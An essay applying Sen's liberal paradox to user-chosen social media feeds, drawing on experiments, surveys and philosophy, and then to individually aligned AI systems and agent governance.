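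Stray and colleagues found no effect on empathy for the other side or on support for partisan violence, which are closer to how people treat each other. Of the two rankings that resembled MySky's, only the one that also moved toxic posts down had a significant effect on polarization by itself. A reader who turned up MySky's weight on constructiveness might therefore become slightly less hostile, but these results are weak evidence that other people would notice.

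A feed can also affect others through its reader's politics, since everyone lives under the governments that voters elect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users of X to use the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved to the right on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime. People who switched to the chronological feed did not move to the left. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the opposing party.

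Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It showed them posts from conservative activists, and some people followed those activists and kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. Ana's choice of feed this month can therefore shape what she sees and thinks after she switches to another. The experiment found a change in opinion that could affect other people, but it did not measure votes and does not show that anyone else was affected.

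### A few participants in an unchanged network

In most of these experiments, the participants' friends and the people they followed kept their old feeds. If a filter makes Ana write more politely, Ben may answer more politely too, but an experiment that recruits Ana but not Ben is unlikely to record his reply. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would reduce polarization more than they measured if a platform adopted them for everyone, because users would influence each other and creators would have different incentives.

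In the 2022 experiment, when the toxicity that participants saw fell by 73%, the toxicity of what they wrote on Twitter fell by about a quarter, or roughly one third as much. As a rough illustration, if everyone on a platform responded in that proportion and read only what the others wrote, a new filter that made their feeds 9% less toxic would lead them to write posts that were 3% less toxic. Those posts would reduce the toxicity of their feeds by another 3%, which would reduce that of their posts by another 1%, and so on. Altogether, the toxicity of their feeds would fall by 9 + 3 + 1 + … = 13.5%, and that of their posts by 4.5%. An experiment on a few scattered users would find only the initial 3% fall in the toxicity of posts. If people respond as little as the Nextdoor trials suggest, however, there would be almost no further reduction beyond the filter's direct effect on feeds.

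*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate how the effects of a change depend on the share of users it covers. Such models can suggest what might happen if a change reached all users, but their estimates depend on assumptions about how people respond to each other, which small experiments cannot check. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread, so studies of readers' short-term beliefs miss its gradual effect on what people post.

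The experiments may therefore understate the effects of a filter that millions adopt. They are a better guide to the effects of one person changing a filter when nobody else does, which is the decision each user of a user-chosen feed makes.

### What readers do when they have the controls

A defender of user choice needs to know which feeds people choose as well as how assigned feeds affect them, because people might not choose the feeds that make them kinder. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, a US poll from September 2026, found that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. Heavy users probably write a large share of posts, so their choices may affect others disproportionately.

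In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026) studied people using such controls. They posted the paper in July 2026, but it dates from 2024, and they recruited its 102 participants, all American voters, in 2021. Each participant rated 30 political news articles in a session of about an hour. A recommender started from a questionnaire about their opinions and learned from their ratings. Half the participants could also see and adjust what it had inferred about them, using sliders for their interest in each of 11 topics and for how liberal or conservative the articles on each topic should be.

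Liu and colleagues scored the extremeness of each person's recommendations from 0 (every article centrist) to 2 (every article strongly liberal or strongly conservative). The table shows the average change in this score over the session, with participants grouped by how extreme their recommendations were at the start.

| Extremeness at the start | Change with sliders | Change without sliders |
|---|---|---|
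| Highest third | −0.40 | Very little |
| Middle third | −0.43 | Very little |
| Lowest third | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Everyone | −0.20 | −0.08 |

Most people with sliders moved towards less extreme news, but the third who started with the most moderate recommendations tended to move towards more extreme news. Their average rise in extremity could have been chance on its own, though the difference between them and the same third without sliders was significant. The political variety of the recommendations fell by about the same amount with sliders as without.

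One explanation is that the recommender's initial estimates were poor and people used the sliders to correct them in whichever direction they were wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that users may each be looking for a "sweet spot". If so, the controls gave people more of the news they want, as advocates promise.

Whether that is good for anyone else depends on who moves and how they behave. Suppose ten readers all start with a score of 1. Nine move to 0.8 and one moves to 1.8, so the average feed becomes more moderate, with a score of 0.9. If only people with scores above 1.5 harass others, the number of harassers has still risen from zero to one. The study did not measure how participants treated others, so this is only a possibility, but it is a reason not to rely on choice alone to protect third parties. The few readers most likely to harm others are free to choose feeds that encourage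 them to do so.

### Paying for everyone to leave

None of these experiments tested whether people would give up their own choice if everybody else did the same. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) did test this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, but for whole platforms. They had American college students put prices on leaving TikTok and Instagram. Real money depended on the answers, which gave the students a reason not to exaggerate.

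Researchers usually measure what an account is worth to someone by asking how much that person would need to be paid to deactivate it. According to a summary of an early version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, student users wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if others in their network stayed. By this measure, which assumes that everyone else stays, both platforms make their users better off. When the researchers asked about deactivating everyone's accounts, including their own, the students would instead pay $28 for this to happen on TikTok and $10 on Instagram.

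People without accounts would also pay to have others leave the platforms, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, according to a Becker Friedman Institute brief on the research. The Institute also reports that users value TikTok 33% more when their peers are on it, so an account worth $59 with peers there would be worth about $44 without them. These figures may come from different versions of the paper, but combining them gives a rough table for the average TikTok user, in dollars compared with the present.

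| | Others stay on TikTok | Others leave TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| The student stays | 0 | 28 + 44 = 72 |
| The student leaves | −59 | 28 |

The student does better by staying, whatever the others do, but the average student is better off if everyone leaves than if everyone stays. This is the same Prisoner's Dilemma that Ana and Ben faced over the partisan channel, and an agreement to leave would be just as hard to keep.

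This is close to a measured case of people being made worse off by their own free choices, but it is not Sen's conflict because the students were not unanimous. In the early version, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a summary of a 2024 version, gives 60% and 46%. A ban on TikTok would therefore hurt a large minority of its users. The average user would pay for everyone to leave, so those who gained from a ban could in principle compensate those who lost, if millions of people could strike such a deal.

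The figures also come only from the college students in the experiment, and Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* limits the finding to them. Students may feel more pressure than older people to be where their friends are. They were also putting a price on a campus without TikTok, which few of them can have experienced.

Choosing a filter is a smaller step than leaving a platform, but it could produce a similar trap. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks in an experiment with 664 people. Readers' symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points, although the researchers had expected that hiding the posts might help. Hiding a similar number of harmless posts at random had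 no such effect.

Loneliness rose as well, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The researchers argue that hostile posts often show what friends and political allies are arguing about, so a reader who no longer sees those posts loses touch. If such a filter also makes its user's own posts milder, as the 2022 experiment found, the user is harmed while other people get much of the benefit. Someone choosing only for themselves would then have good reason to turn the filter off.

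People would not necessarily all be better off if everyone kept the filter on. Part of the loneliness may come from missing a conversation that friends are still having, and that part might disappear if the friends used the filter too. But participants also came to think less well of their own morals compared with other people's, perhaps because they saw less bad behaviour to compare themselves with, and that would not change if everyone used the filter.

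Researchers could find out by giving the filter to whole groups of friends and comparing them with people who use it alone. Bluesky would suit this experiment because its open design lets independent researchers change live feeds and moderation services without the company's help, as *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) explains. Researchers could also record what the participants' friends went on to write, and whether people kept the filter once they were free to drop it.

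## Which concerns about other people's feeds should count

Sen's conflict can arise only among people who care what others see. The experiments on toxic and partisan posts give them some reason to care, though not a strong one, since the measured effects on readers' conduct were small or uncertain. Many people care anyway, and surveys show roughly how many, but whose concern deserves weight depends on why they object, not on how many do.

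### How common the concern is

*Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?* (Jhaver and Zhang, 2023) reports a late 2022 survey of 984 American adults about hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content. For each, participants chose between having the platform remove such posts for everyone and letting each user decide how much to filter out. Small majorities chose to let each user decide, but the rest, nearly half, wanted the posts removed for everyone.

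Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that seeing such posts powerfully influences their own attitudes and behaviour, and then other people's. They thought others were much more affected. W. P. Davison named this belief the third-person effect in 1983.

| | Hate speech | Violent content | Sexually explicit content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of influence on oneself | 3.89 | 3.78 | 3.55 |
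| Average rating of influence on others | 5.28 | 5.19 | 4.99 |
| Share who would let each user decide | 52.4% | 52.0% | 55.3% |
| Odds of that choice, for each extra point of influence on others | × 0.74 | × 0.75 | × 0.86 |

The last row adjusts for age, politics and several other differences between participants. For example, someone with a 52% chance of leaving the decision about hate speech to each user would have about a 45% chance if they rated its influence on others one point higher. By contrast, participants with above-median support for free speech had between 2.0 and 2.7 times the odds of leaving the decision to each user.

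Preferring removal wasn't necessarily nosy, since some participants may just have wanted to avoid adjusting a filter. Many also supported both bans and personal filters. About 73% at least somewhat agreed that platforms should ban hate speech, and 70% that platforms should offer personal tools for filtering it, so at least 43% agreed with both.

Jhaver and Zhang conclude that people overestimate how much these posts affect others. In a representative sample, "other people" are largely the same people who are rating themselves, so the average ratings for self and others should be close. The gap between them could mean that participants overestimated the influence on others or that they underestimated the influence on themselves. The survey also recorded everyone's beliefs only once, so it can't show that the third-person effect causes support for bans. Someone who already wants a ban might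 exaggerate the influence on others to justify it.

Some people have nosy preferences of the opposite kind. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) reports that some participants objected to other users having tools to filter out offensive posts, because they thought everybody should be more open-minded. Ben similarly wanted Ana to watch a channel she would rather avoid.

Support for removing posts can be much higher when a survey uses an extreme example and doesn't offer personal filters as an answer. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in ten countries a dehumanizing post about someone's ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. Of these people, 72.4% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend its author, and only 6.9% wanted it to do nothing. Support for removal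 or suspension ranged from 56.1% in the United States to 82.1% in France and varied little with the target of the post. According to the University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows*, which covers the same ten countries, 79% thought platforms should remove incitement to violence.

These opinions can change quickly. In Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online content* (2025), 58% of American adults wanted technology companies to restrict extremely violent content even if this limited freedom of information, down from 71% two years earlier. Support for restricting false information fell from 65% to 60%.

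The clearest evidence of nosy preferences concerns children. *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (Gottfried and Anderson, 2026) reports that 56% of 9,750 American adults supported such a ban and 21% opposed it. None of these adults would lose an account. Among parents of children under 18, who may have been thinking of their own families, 65% supported the ban, but so did 52% of the other adults.

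Nosy preferences are therefore common, but Sen's conflict also requires people to care more about someone else's feed than about their own, as Ana and Ben did. Someone who wants hate speech hidden from everyone probably wants it out of their own feed too. None of these surveys asked whether people would accept seeing it themselves to keep a stranger from seeing it, which is the kind of trade-off that produces the cycle.

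### The case for discounting them

Suppose Dee gains 5 units of welfare from watching a channel, and every stranger who dislikes the idea loses 0.001. If 10,000 strangers feel this way, they lose 10 units in total, and maximizing total welfare would require taking the channel away from her. The philosopher Bernard Williams used a much darker case, in which a prejudiced majority wants to remove a small minority whose presence it finds disagreeable. R. M. Hare, defending utilitarianism, replied that real people's hatreds are never strong enough for this to matter. But they don't have to be strong if enough people share them, as Chang points out, and on a large platform enough people usually do.

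John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* offers one way to protect Dee. Mill held that society may interfere with someone against their will only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. (He exempted children, so his principle doesn't necessarily rule out a ban for under-16s.) The principle would protect very little if disliking what Dee watches counted as harm. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, therefore separates people's preferences from their interests. On Green's reading of Mill, merely preferring that Dee not watch the channel doesn't give someone an interest that her watching could damage.

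The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what others get. A white applicant who supports a segregated law school because it improves his own chances has a personal preference, while one who supports it out of contempt for Black people has an external preference. Dworkin thought a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences. Otherwise people's prospects would depend partly on how much others liked them or approved of their way of life, and the theory would no longer treat everyone as equals.

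John Harsanyi, an economist, at first excluded less. He left out sadism, envy, resentment and malice, but kept people's special concern for family and friends. He argued that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt another. Chang reports that Harsanyi later excluded all external preferences, including kind ones. A preference for helping one's friends is still partial, and in a public decision it favours people with many friends.

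Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, defends this kind of filtering as an alternative to rights. Theorists often respond to ugly preferences by giving rights to the people those preferences would harm. Goodin thinks they should first try to filter the preferences, which requires looking at the motives behind a person's ranking of social states. The ranking alone doesn't show whether Ana wants Ben to skip the channel out of snobbery, kindness or fear.

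All these filters let somebody else decide which of a person's preferences to ignore, but Sen also described people who decide this for themselves. In a passage that Craven (1982) quotes, a liberal individual wants his preferences to count only where they are compatible with other people's preferences over their own protected spheres. Suppose Ben is liberal in this sense and knows that Ana's right puts "neither" above "only Ana", while his own right puts "only Ben" above "neither". Together, these rankings put "only Ben" above "only Ana", so he doesn't ask for his opposite preference to count. The Pareto condition then has no unanimous preference to apply to, and the cycle disappears.

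Craven adds that a third person who is liberal in this way would be enough, but relying on such a person seems too easy, for the same reason that relying on one indifferent stranger did. Ben's restraint is more convincing because he is one of the two people who would gain from overriding the rights.

### The case for counting them

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued, against Dworkin, that if equal respect means giving everyone's preferences equal weight, ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Chang agrees that Dworkin's charge of "double counting" assumes what it is meant to prove, since counting an external preference counts it twice only if it shouldn't have counted in the first place. Dworkin later said that he meant the phrase to summarize his argument, not to make it.

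A broad filter can also discard concerns that hardly anybody would call meddling. *Aggregation* lists paternalism as a nosy preference, along with wanting bomb-making instructions or other people's private data to stay hidden, wanting others to be treated fairly, and not wanting AI systems to deceive them. A platform that ignored every preference about other people's feeds would seem to have no reason to remove bomb-making instructions if their readers were happy to have them.

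Dworkin's filter handles the bomb case well. People have a personal preference for not being blown up, and it counts even though satisfying it means changing somebody else's feed. The person whose data has leaked also has a personal complaint. Fairness is harder, because a person can want others to be treated fairly without having anything at stake. Dworkin's argument would exclude that preference along with a racist's, since both are views about how society should distribute things.

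A platform can leave a view out of the count and still consider the reasons for it. The political theorist Brian Barry, whom Chang cites, thought it would be eccentric for a utilitarian to count Barry's judgement about social welfare as part of social welfare. If Barry thinks a policy is unfair, he wants people to consider whether he is right, not to compensate him for his disappointment. The same applies to the 56% of adults who favour a ban for under-16s. There may be enough of them to decide an election, but the case for the ban depends on what social media does to teenagers. A platform can examine the evidence on that without counting the adults' displeasure.

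The reply works well for judgements but less well for attachments. A mother's own life goes worse when her daughter's does, so her concern for her daughter is more than an opinion for others to assess. Excluding that concern may keep public decisions impartial, but it leaves out much of what matters to her.

### Four objections to someone else's feed

Ana thinks celebrity gossip is stupid and wishes Ben didn't read it. He doesn't discuss it with her, and it doesn't change how he treats her. Her objection is a preference about how someone else lives. Mill and Dworkin would both discount it, and counting it would make Ben's freedom to read gossip depend on how many people shared her opinion. Harsanyi's original list of preferences to exclude might not cover it, since contempt for gossip needn't involve malice. Ana can still tell Ben what she thinks of his reading.

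Now suppose Eli, Dee's adult brother, has started watching videos that praise political violence, and Dee wants them out of his feed. She worries partly for Eli, who could ruin his life. Mill would not accept this as a reason to interfere. Harsanyi might if false claims have misled Eli, because Harsanyi wanted to satisfy the preferences people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully. Dee also misses being able to talk to her brother, and she is afraid he will attack somebody, possibly her.

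Only the fear of an attack is clearly a complaint of injury. One could separate it from the other concerns by asking whether Dee would still object if she knew that Eli would never act on the videos. If so, her remaining objection concerns his character, his welfare or their relationship. But nobody knows what Eli will do. Suppose that one viewer in 100,000 commits an attack because of such videos, and a million people watch them. Hiding the videos from everyone would prevent ten attacks and override the choices of 999,990 people who would have harmed nobody. Some would think this clearly worthwhile, while others would want to know what else the same rule would hide. The distinction between taste and injury doesn't determine how high the risk must be for a worry to count as a complaint of injury.

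After an attack, the injuries are certain, but it may be unclear whether a feed contributed to them. Lala's *TikTok the Tortfeasor* describes two American lawsuits over such attacks. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks argued that Facebook's algorithms had put posts encouraging violence into the attackers' feeds. The court held that section 230 protected Facebook, because matching posts to readers' interests is part of what a publisher does. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that three platforms had aided an ISIS attack on a nightclub in Turkey, without ruling on section 230. Both sets of plaintiffs lost, but neither court dismissed their injuries as matters of taste. Someone in Dee's position would have an even weaker legal case, although she might have a better chance of preventing the harm.

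The distinction between taste and injury therefore separates Dee's reasons from one another but doesn't set her apart from other people who object. She has several reasons at once, and a platform that receives only her request can't determine how much each one contributed to it.

Cal's complaint about the false bribery post is easier to classify. His preference is nosy because it is about his editor's feed, but he could lose his job. Even here, a filter needs a careful definition of a "good". Chang notes that Dworkin never specified what counts as one, and suggests that Dworkin may have meant only things like a person's own sensory or physical experiences. Cal's reputation might not count under that definition, so a filter that lets his complaint through has to treat his reputation as part of his own condition.

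Injury alone isn't enough for a concern to count, though. If the post were true, Cal would want to hide it just as much and might lose the same job, but few people would think he had a right to keep it from his editor. So somebody has to judge whether the accusation is false.

Cal's case also supports part of Dworkin's argument. Suppose 10,000 admirers want the post removed out of sympathy for him, while a reporter nobody likes faces the same lie. If the admirers' preferences counted, Cal would get more protection than the other reporter for the same injury. Each reporter's own complaint should be enough.

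Finally, suppose a former partner shares intimate images of Fay without her consent. Unlike the lie about Cal, the images are genuine, so no correction could repair the damage. *Aggregation* describes the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by its sender, subject, recipient and type, and by the rules for passing it on. On this account, the recipient is part of the violation, so Fay suffers another breach of privacy each time the images reach a new viewer, whatever that person does next.

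Filtering her own feed does nothing for Fay, who did not agree to the images being published. Filtering other people's feeds does little more, because the people most eager to see the images are the least likely to hide them. Her objection concerns what others see, but it would be wrong to discount it as a preference about their lives. If Fay had published the same images willingly, a stranger who wanted them hidden from other adults would have only a taste about what those adults look at. The feeds could be identical in both cases, so a list of who sees what doesn't show whether Fay agreed, which is the difference between them.

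### What filtering does to Sen's theorem

A filter can remove Sen's conflict in two ways. The platform can filter each person's ranking before applying the aggregation rule. This restricts the domain, because the rule no longer has to work for every possible combination of preferences. Or the rule can accept the full rankings but follow a unanimous preference only if it survives the filter, which weakens the Pareto condition. The outcome may be the same, but the second is a more open description of what the platform does, because Ana and Ben still both prefer "only Ana" after the platform has decided to ignore that preference.

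Which filter the platform chooses makes a large difference in their case.

| Preferences that the filter ignores | Effect on Ana's and Ben's preferences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malice, envy and the like | None, since neither means the other harm | The cycle remains |
| All external preferences | Removes what each wants for the other | "Only Ben" ranks first |
| Those that a liberal individual gives up | Removes the unanimous preference if either of them is liberal | "Only Ben" ranks first |
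| External preferences, unless everyone agrees | None on the pair where they agree | "Only Ana" ranks above "only Ben", and a right gives way |

Ignoring all external preferences reverses the agreement between Ana and Ben, because each likes their own feed better in "only Ben". Excluding only malicious preferences would settle the story of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, where Lewd wants Prude to suffer, but not the dispute over the channel, where Ana and Ben both mean well.

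The last row is Chang's position. He would ignore external preferences when one person's interests compete with another's, but he thinks it illiberal to overrule people who have all put such preferences above their own reading. He therefore rejects a Pareto condition based only on personal preferences, though he notes that it would remove the conflict. Mill's principle gives Chang some support. On Green's reading, it permits whatever a group agrees on if nobody outside the group suffers an injury. It would therefore let Ana and Ben move together from "only Ben" to "only Ana", then let Ana drop the channel, and then let Ben start watching it again. These steps form a cycle, but permitting all three involves no contradiction, because permitting a change doesn't rank one state above another.

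A filter that removes every taste about other people's lives still leaves some conflicts, because complaints of injury can also produce Sen's cycle. Suppose a gossip account spreads lies about both Ana and Ben. Each gains 1 from reading it and loses 2 when the other reads it. Each is better off reading it whatever the other does, so under free choice both read it and each gets 1 − 2 = −1. If neither read it, each would get 0. A filter that protects reputations has to count these losses. The natural remedy is to remove the account or to limit the right to choose what to read, by deciding that reading lies about someone else is not purely the reader's own business.

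Somebody has to make these decisions. The person objecting is a poor choice, because if injuries count and tastes don't, people have a reason to describe their tastes as injuries. A court can examine evidence about Cal's accusation or Fay's consent, but it can't review every post. Platforms can act faster, but they would then be making choices for everybody that user-chosen feeds were supposed to leave to each reader.

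Voters could choose the filter, but many would vote according to what they want others to see, so the disputed preferences would influence whether they count. Dworkin saw a similar problem in ordinary democratic votes, which can't separate personal from external preferences. He proposed protecting certain liberties, including free expression, from the majority in advance where external preferences were likely to decide the result. People would still have to agree on who should choose these liberties. When the Oxford survey asked who should be mainly responsible for making social media safe, 35% chose the platforms, 31% individual citizens and 30% governments.

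## What Sen's theorem implies for AI systems aligned to one user each

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. As with a shared feed, the difficulty is that people want different things, so a chatbot that answers everyone alike has to follow somebody's idea of a good answer. Giving each user a chatbot that follows that user's values seems to avoid this difficulty. One argument for a similar approach starts from Sen's theorem.

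Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. Each of these people has a "protected domain" of pairs of outputs that differ only in ways private to that person. Protecting two or more of these domains can conflict with the Pareto condition. Mishra concludes that this method cannot align one model with all its users, and that developers should instead build a family of models, each aligned with a particular group or task.

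### Mishra's example and its repair

The paper's example has three possible outputs about a political party, X. Output 1 is that X is fascist, output 2 is that it is not, and output 3 is that its agenda is too complicated for either label. From best to worst, reinforcer A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and reinforcer B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets B decide between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 3. B's choices put 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, which Mishra takes to be inconsistent with the Pareto condition.

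The two are consistent. The result, 2 above 3 above 1, is B's own ranking, and it respects the only unanimous preference, which is for 3 over 1. Minimal liberalism also requires at least two people with rights, and A has none.

Two changes repair the example. Let B rank the outputs 1, 2, 3, and let A decide between 1 and 3.

| | Outputs 1 and 3 | Outputs 2 and 3 | Outputs 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
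| Mishra's version | 3, by B's right | 2, by B's right | No unanimous preference |
| Repaired version | 3, by A's right | 2, by B's right | 1, by the Pareto condition |

In the repaired version, output 2 ranks above output 3, 3 above 1, and 1 above 2, which is a cycle. A and B now have the same rankings as Ana and Ben had over the partisan channel, with output 3 replacing "neither", output 1 replacing "only Ana", and output 2 replacing "only Ben". Both changes are needed to produce a cycle.

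The slip doesn't affect the theorem, but some of Mishra's conclusions are too strong even with an example that works. Mishra concludes that any system trained in this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. But as in the channel example, only two of the 36 possible combinations of strict rankings produce a cycle, and a developer who gave up the Pareto condition could respect both A's and B's rights in all 36.

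### When everyone gets the same answer

The repaired example contains a cycle, but it is still a strange example of a conflict about liberty. If one model serves everybody, A's power to choose between outputs 1 and 3 also determines what B will read. *Single-crossing dominance* calls Sen's condition sensible for personal matters, but a shared answer about a political party is not a personal matter.

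Parikh suggests how to state the missing assumption. Each person *i* has a separate world *W*ᵢ, the whole world is the product of these, and *i*'s actions can change only *W*ᵢ. If users have separate assistants, the social state can be any list of answers (*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ). If they share one answer, the state must be (*y*, *y*, …, *y*). No two such states differ only in Ana's entry, so no choice between them belongs to her alone.

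A shared answer does raise problems, but they are problems of voting. In another of Mishra's examples, 30% of the reinforcers rank three outputs 1, 2, 3; 45% rank them 2, 3, 1; and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. These rankings produce a cycle that involves nobody's rights: 55% prefer 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1. Whichever output the developer picks, a majority prefers another.

People who rate a shared model can also gain by exaggerating. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two other people to give it 6. An honest rating would make the average 5, while a rating of 0 would make it 4, which is closer to what this person wants. Using the median instead would remove the incentive to exaggerate, because the median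 is 6 either way. Giving each rater a model that learns only from that person's ratings would also remove it.

Whether answers can differ between users matters more than the number of models. In one of Mishra's cases, a person using a chatbot in a classroom doesn't want to encounter language they consider racist. A single model could satisfy this wish if each user could set a filter. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes "steerable" models of this kind, which let users choose among value perspectives within safe limits. A separate model for teachers may still give all teachers the same answer, and a teacher who disagrees with the others would gain little from it. Mishra's recommendation reduces the number of people who have to agree, but the problem remains within each group.

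### When everyone gets their own answer

Suppose A and B are Ana and Ben, and each has an assistant that gives whichever of the three outputs its user chooses. If both care only about their own answers, Ana gets her favourite, output 3, and Ben gets his, output 1. The cycle disappears only because neither cares which output the other gets.

Suppose instead that Ana and Ben each care more about whether the other hears output 1 than about hearing it themselves, as they did with the partisan channel. If they choose separately, Ana's assistant still gives output 3 and Ben's gives output 1, but both would prefer the reverse.

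Individual alignment therefore more than satisfies minimal liberalism, since each person controls everything in their own entry. For the same reason, it is still subject to Sen's conflict with the Pareto condition. Someone who starts from Mishra's premises and recommends a separate model for every user is in effect choosing to put rights above unanimous preferences when the two conflict. Sen's theorem doesn't justify that choice, though there are good arguments for making it.

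People have some reason to care what AI assistants tell others. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given basic demographic information, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. It also cites one in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. Assistants this persuasive could presumably also lead people to adopt false beliefs.

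Tomašev and colleagues also modelled a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each person's values move towards those of their neighbours and towards the assistant's estimate of that person's values, which may be out of date. If Ana's position on a question is *V* and her assistant's estimate of it is *M*, the assistant moves her by α(*M* − *V*), where α is the strength of its influence. Say Ana has moved from 0 to 1, her assistant still estimates her position as 0, and α is 0.5. The assistant pulls her back to 0.5. Say Ben is also at 1, Ana is his only neighbour, and neighbours have a weight of 0.2. Ben then moves to 0.9, even though his own assistant estimated his position correctly.

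Their main worry is "value lock-in", in which assistants that adapt too slowly hold people and groups to values that no longer suit their circumstances. The influence of neighbours on each other is an assumption of the model, not something measured, so we can't tell from it how large the effect on Ben would be. But the model describes a way that aligning an assistant with Ana could change somebody else.

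### The case for individual alignment

*Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, a student essay by aashishreddy on Substack, accepts Mishra's argument and goes further, recommending individually tailored AI systems that serve diverse interests "while mitigating potential externalities". If externalities include only injuries, Ana's objection to what Ben hears can't stop him from hearing it. But counting every effect that somebody dislikes would bring back the objections that individual alignment was supposed to set aside.

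Laukkonen and colleagues argue more broadly that reasonable communities will keep disagreeing about what a good life is, that much of the relevant knowledge is local, and that any central attempt to define a good life for everyone becomes paternalistic or authoritarian. They draw on Cass Sunstein's liberal account, in which AI should preserve people's freedom of choice and dignity. AI may help people with missing information and biases, but it should not commit them to a single conception of the good. They contrast this account with China, where the law requires generative AI to align with core socialist values.

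Their proposals include a market in alignment that works like middleware. A parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, a user could download a free-speech module, and an online community could set up a council to decide how strict the AI agents in its space should be. Only the user is clearly choosing for themselves. The parent chooses for a child, and the council chooses for everyone in the community, so the council needs its own voting rule.

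Laukkonen and colleagues make this case for choice while rejecting the idea that people's preferences are private. They say that a user is not "an atomized unit of preference" and that one person's flourishing is hard to separate from that of their family or society. Their argument is mainly about who should judge what is good, and a central authority may judge badly even when people's choices affect each other. The argument therefore holds up better than a defence based on private preferences, but it helps less with conflicts between users. They also think safety, unlike flourishing, can tolerate some central control.

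Conitzer and colleagues compare building separate AI systems to splitting up a group of people who can't agree on a restaurant. Splitting up is often better than making a minority eat somewhere they really dislike. But it can divide people unnecessarily, and a national government may need one system for all its citizens. Unlike diners at different restaurants, who can ignore each other, AI systems with different goals may have to interact and could come into conflict. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that it might be best to avoid having AI systems with competing goals, if possible.

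### The case for adding social goals

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one example of failed direct alignment, Ted wants to avoid bias, so he leaves race out of the data for a program that screens job applicants, but the program picks up race from names and addresses anyway. Social alignment fails in the case of Mark, whose recommendation system keeps people engaged on a social network, as he intended, but makes them more polarized.

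Mark is the operator, not a user. If each user could align the system with themselves, they might choose less engaging feeds, and some of the harm might disappear even if the system had no social goal. The remaining harm would come from feeds that users wanted.

Korinek and Balwit accept that no procedure will produce a complete social ranking for AI systems to follow, and they would settle for the part on which people broadly agree. According to aashishreddy, this part includes avoiding loss of life and harmful discrimination, and where society disagrees, AI systems should fall back on individual rights. The essay objects that Sen's theorem causes trouble for combining agreement and rights in this way. The two can clash even if rights apply only where people disagree. In Sen's cycle, Ana and Ben agree about one pair of states, and their rights settle the two pairs on which they disagree.

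The scheme therefore needs a further rule for such cases, perhaps that the agreement overrides one of the rights. Keeping the list of agreed goals short would also prevent most conflicts. For example, an agreement that AI systems should not help to kill people doesn't conflict with anyone's right to a neutral answer about a political party.

The need for social goals is clearer when AI systems act on a user's behalf. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that "single-single" alignment, between one agent and one person, is too narrow. An agent that runs an online business might charge some customers unfairly high prices or buy products that do serious environmental damage. Aligning the agent with its user wouldn't prevent these harms if the user wanted the profits, and a malicious user would benefit most from an agent that did exactly as instructed.

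Kolt draws on the common law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Lawyers have long recognized that delegation can increase risks to the public, partly because it lets people do more business than they could alone. The law also covers agents who act for several people, called principals. A trustee, for example, may have to treat all the beneficiaries impartially. Principals can sometimes resolve a conflict by consenting to it, but Kolt thinks it would be impractical, if not impossible, to get informed consent from the millions of principals a popular AI agent might have. Kolt leaves open whose interests these agents should serve.

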